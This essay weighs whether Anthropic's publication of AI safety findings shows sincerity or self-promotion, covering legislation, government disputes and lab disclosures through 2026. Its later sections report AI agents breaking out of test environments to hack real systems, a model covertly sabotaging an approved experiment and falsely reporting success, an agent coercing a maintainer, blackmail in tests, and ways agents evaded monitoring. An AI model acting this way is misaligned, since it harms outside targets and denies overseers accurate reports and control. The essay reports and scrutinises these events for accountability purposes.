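Publication alone is weak evidence of sincerity, because a self-promoting company might publish the same results. Suppose a reader thinks Anthropic is equally likely to be sincere or self-promoting, and that a sincere company would publish the blackmail results 90% of the time and a self-promoting one 80%. Publication then raises the probability of sincerity only from 50% to 53%. If 50% of sincere companies but only 10% of self-promoting ones would take some other step, seeing Anthropic take it would raise the probability from 50% to 83%. These percentages are invented, but they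 show why the difference between the two rates matters more than how admirable the act looks.

Costly acts can produce such a difference, provided that a self-promoting company would find the cost too high. Advertising is expensive too, and cynical companies buy plenty of it. Anthropic's best-known acts mostly combined a cost with some benefit:

| Act | Cost to Anthropic | Possible commercial benefit |
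|---|---|---|
| Publishing the blackmail results | Alarming headlines and distrust among users | Attention and influence with policymakers |
| Printing Apollo's advice against deploying an early Opus 4 | A damaging verdict for rivals to quote | A reputation for candour |
| Delaying computer use for consumers | Early sales and an eye-catching launch | Less risk of a scandal |
| Restricting Claude Mythos | Sales from a general release | Publicity and an air of exclusivity |
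| Arguing for AI regulation | A public fight with the White House's AI adviser | Rules that might burden smaller rivals |

Of these, publishing Apollo's advice is the best evidence of sincerity. The Mythos restriction is more ambiguous, because scarcity can increase demand, but Willison, who has no competing model to sell, wrote that limiting it to security researchers "sounds necessary to me". *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) follows the company from a 19,000-word warning essay to a White House shutdown in June 2026. Anthropic did not choose the shutdown, so it is weaker evidence of the company's motives.

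People at a company can also support the same publication for different reasons. An alignment researcher may want to prevent a disaster, while a colleague in sales may welcome the coverage.

A commercial benefit doesn't make a finding false. In Altman's comparison, the price of the shelter doesn't show whether the bomb is real. A financial interest is a good reason to check a result and to ask which others the company hasn't published. The same standard applies to the critics. The Center for AI Safety published its charges when Anthropic's share sale would bring them the most attention, but that timing doesn't make them less likely to be true.

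### When openness brings a backlash

Goldman's article also raised the concern that if a company attracts anger for publishing its model's bad behaviour, others might reveal less about theirs. Michael Gerstenhaber, who led Anthropic's AI platform product, told her the company hoped instead that sharing its safety standards would put pressure on all the laboratories to improve.

The fear-marketing charge adds to the problem Goldman described, because a company that hides a bad result avoids both the embarrassing headline and the accusation that it wanted one. Hiding results would hurt outside researchers, among others. Goldman quotes one of them, Nathan Lambert, as saying that "people like me" need this information to keep track of the technology.

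Goldman's evidence that openness was already suffering is weaker. In the spring of 2025, Google published its Gemini 2.5 Pro model card weeks late, and one governance expert called it "meager". OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Both came before the reaction to Opus 4, so that reaction can't have caused them. OpenAI had also just launched a public hub for its safety evaluations, so Goldman's warning was still a prediction.

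## What happened to Mann's claims by the end of 2026

Mann's defence depended on how legislators, policymakers and other laboratories would respond to the findings, and on whether models' misbehaviour in tests indicated real danger. By December 2026 there was evidence on each point, most of it mixed.

### The blackmail test reaches legislators

At least one member of Congress had heard of the blackmail test before Mann's interview came out. On 25 June 2025, Representative Neal Dunn raised it with Anthropic's Jack Clark at a hearing of the House select committee on competition with China. Dunn knew about the test from Clark's newsletter and stressed that it was an experiment. He was still troubled by the idea that his own computer could turn on him and use his banking data, and he asked whether he should worry (U.S. Congress, 2025).

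Clark told him not to, because AI companies do this research "and publish it openly". He then brought up Chinese models, whose faults Americans might never hear about. Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better." Dunn had the main facts and the main caveat, as Mann would have wanted. But Clark offered publication as a reason for calm, even though publishing a fault doesn't fix it.

The test's influence is clearer in California. In *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the AI safety bill for a hearing on 11 September, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the test among cases of models evading human oversight and called it "even more troubling" than the others. They noted that all of these behaviours came from research settings and that experts disagreed about the risk. They did not mention that Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model only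 two options. They also retold the story of GPT-4 and the captcha without mentioning that researchers had helped the model, the omission that Quanta Magazine later criticised.

Amodei also cited the result when Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that week, telling KQED that testers had seen Claude 4 "resisting being shut down or blackmailing employees". He argued that if Anthropic could do such testing while growing fast and making a profit, other large companies could too. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, called Anthropic "a courageous and steadfast champion" of responsible innovation. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill later that month.

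The link between the test and the law is weak, however. SB 53 grew out of a working group that Newsom set up after he vetoed its predecessor in 2024, before Opus 4 existed. The blackmail result reached legislators in a few lines of a long analysis, and there is no good evidence that it changed a vote.

SB 53 requires something like Anthropic's practice. Large developers must publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. But the law probably would not have required Anthropic to publish the blackmail test, because it defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Extortion by an unsupervised model can count only if it causes harm on that scale. Developers must also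 report certain incidents to the state, including some in which a model deceives them, but not when the deception occurs in a test designed to elicit it.

Amendments had also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law therefore still depends heavily on companies being candid.

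Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal programme under which developers would submit information to the Department of Energy before deploying advanced systems, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office. The U.S. Congress record for the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) shows that the bill went to the Commerce Committee. The bill resembles Anthropic's practice, but this doesn't show that Anthropic's findings inspired it.

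Anthropic's reports about what outsiders could do with Claude had a more visible effect. In November 2025 the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked the company to testify, citing its disclosures and reports that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude in an espionage campaign. In 2026 an article posted by Rep. Min's office described lawmakers as worried about Anthropic's announcement about Mythos. These cases are closer to Mann's bioweapons example than to the blackmail test.

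### Trust in Washington

In its letter, the Homeland Security Committee acknowledged Anthropic's "central role" in detecting and disrupting the espionage, which is some support for Mann's claim that openness earns trust. The company's relations with the executive branch went much worse.

By March 2026 the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over limits on military use. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* says the designation followed Anthropic's refusal to remove guardrails. At a Senate hearing, Mark Kelly pointed out that the statute concerns an adversary who might sabotage or subvert national security systems, according to a transcript from his office.

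In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, that the majority had accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That reasoning is awkward for any safety-focused developer, because alignment research also requires the ability to change how a model behaves. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

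The second clash came in June, when the Commerce Department placed Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls that barred access by foreign nationals, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no way to check its users' citizenship, so it withdrew the models entirely. The official reason for the controls was a reported method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, apparently found by Amazon. Anthropic said the method had exposed only minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. Sacks indicated that the government would lift the controls once Anthropic fixed the problem.

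Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue its case. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated having thrown the company out of his department. The withdrawal was temporary, and by December a successor, Fable 5.2, was on general release.

Stan wrote that no company had seen its warnings "turned against it quite so brutally". But the official grounds were limits on military use in one dispute and a weakness in the safeguards in the other. The California ruling supports the view that the government retaliated against Anthropic's speech, though in a dispute over how the military could use Claude. Neither dispute shows that officials punished Anthropic for publishing the blackmail test.

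The June controls could still discourage openness. If a weakness in a powerful model can get it taken off the market within hours, a laboratory has reason to understate what the model can do or avoid tests that might reveal it, as some observers warned at the time. In August, Sen. Warner's office (2026) announced that five Democratic senators had asked the administration to explain its unpredictable oversight and opaque standards. Unpredictable oversight makes the problem worse, because a company that can't tell which finding will lead to a ban may become wary of reporting any. However, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed serious incidents that summer, within weeks of the controls.

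Lawmakers kept talking to Anthropic throughout. In March, Clark gave a closed briefing to members of both parties on the House Homeland Security Committee, according to an Axios story reposted by BumRushDaShow (2026), in *Scoop*. This suggests that at least some lawmakers thought the company was worth hearing, but a private meeting is weak evidence that they trusted it.

### What made other laboratories disclose

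On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

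Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing its report and urged other laboratories to do similar reviews. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* also attributes the review to the OpenAI incident. In this case Anthropic learned from a rival's disclosure, although Mann had hoped that rivals would learn from Anthropic's openness.

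The disclosure did not settle the argument about motives. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked in its headline whether this was a real worry or marketing, even though the victims this time were real. Representative Greg Casar complained instead that Anthropic was disclosing too little. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) called the company's answers to his questions insufficient because it had not released the logs he requested or said how often its internal models had exceeded their authorised limits in the past year. He also noted that it had started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. Publishing one incident invites questions about others, and a company's reputation for candour can suffer if it doesn't answer them.

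OpenAI continued to publish, and by 16 October it had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Casar's letter says an OpenAI team noticed the models' unauthorised communication in late May, but nobody escalated it. The Hugging Face break-in and the scrutiny after it are therefore more likely to explain these disclosures than Anthropic's reports from the previous year.

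Outside evaluation has a longer history. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists work with both companies as early as March 2023, and OpenAI says it has supported independent testing before release since GPT-4. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The pilot took place months before the Hugging Face break-in, so the July incidents can't explain all of the access.

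They may help explain why evaluators later gained much closer access to the companies' work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's, as Amodei had promised in September. Anthropic also cited the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Anthropic's earlier example may have had some influence on OpenAI, but both companies had signed the accord and were under pressure over real incidents.

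### Evaluators without a veto

A company that reports on itself decides which tests to run and which results to publish. Suppose one laboratory finds ten serious faults and publishes four, while another finds four and publishes them all. Readers would see four faults from each and couldn't tell that the first had withheld six. An evaluator with an employee's access might find the other six, and if the company can't veto publication, the public can learn about them too.

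The terms at Anthropic come fairly close to this. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't block their reports. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, so readers would at least know if something important was missing.

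OpenAI's assessors also publish independently, though the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. For METR's October report *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, two researchers with close access found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. They also learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models train by trial and reward. OpenAI now monitors those runs for its most capable models.

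Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that the group is too small and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, which removes one conflict of interest, but it depends on companies for access. The ban on vetoes protects a report once METR has the evidence to write it, but doesn't guarantee that Anthropic will keep giving METR access.

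The share sale brought a different kind of check, because management is legally liable for how it describes risks to investors in a prospectus. Before Anthropic filed its prospectus, The State of AI argued that talking about catastrophe had done the company little harm and had even been useful to its brand. Gizmodo, citing CNBC, reported that the document would name public hostility to AI as a key risk. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to look for disclosures about serious safety incidents and about whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases.

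This check is limited because a prospectus covers risks to shareholders, and a fault that endangers other people may not threaten the share price. Selling shares also gives a company reason to sound reassuring. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic promoted its September models partly by saying their safeguards would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often. OpenAI, which was further from a share sale, warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work.

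### From simulated failures to real ones

Anthropic's researchers and outside colleagues studied agentic misalignment again in 2026. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four new kinds of failure in simulated tests of models from six developers. Models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence later decisions and coached people to disclose confidential information.

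In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent at an AI company and objected to an experiment that the project lead had approved. It secretly disabled the key part of the experiment, reported a successful run and admitted what it had done only under direct questioning. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. One other model acted covertly once, and the remaining ten never did. Several Claude models also intervened without permission, including Opus 4.6 in 13 of 20 runs, but they told the team.

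Twenty runs are too few to estimate a rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini's 11 out of 20 is about 34% to 74%, and a model with no covert sabotage in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16%. The researchers had also adjusted the scenario while testing it on particular models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They warned against treating the results as a ranking and called them "early warning signs".

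The researchers also noted substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, citing later system cards and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026). In experiments on older Claude models, Kutasov's team trained a model to advise users facing ethical dilemmas. The model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though the dilemmas in training were the user's, not its own. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but did not improve behaviour in separate audits. A low blackmail rate is therefore reassuring only if the model has learned something more general than how to pass the blackmail test. This research is good evidence for Mann's view that finding a fault in the laboratory can help fix it.

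In 2025 Anthropic knew of no case of agentic misalignment outside the laboratory. A year later, Lynch and colleagues cited one. After a volunteer software project rejected an AI agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer responsible to coerce him into changing his mind. This is fairly close to blackmail, since the agent used the man's reputation to put pressure on him, but one case is little evidence of how common such behaviour is.

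The Hugging Face break-in and Claude's own incidents confirm that capable agents will sometimes take harmful, unauthorised actions against real targets to complete a task, but not that a model will threaten someone to avoid being replaced. The OpenAI agents mostly seemed to be trying to find out how their test was scored, and Anthropic found no sign that Claude had any goal beyond its assigned exercise.

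Anthropic's later assessment of its incidents, by then four, contains evidence for and against the value of laboratory findings. Earlier system cards had described milder forms of the same recklessness and the same tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing. But the company acknowledged that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". In a later simulation based on one incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

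The assessment also corrected Anthropic's first account of the incidents. In July the company had called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because Claude had written that it believed it was in a simulation. Further experiments on Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying case, showed that clearer evidence that the target was real did little to change its behaviour until that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. The correction made the company look worse, so publishing it is some evidence of candour.

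All four incidents happened during safety testing. Mann had considered the laboratory the safe place for such testing, but a configuration error had left these tests connected to the open internet.
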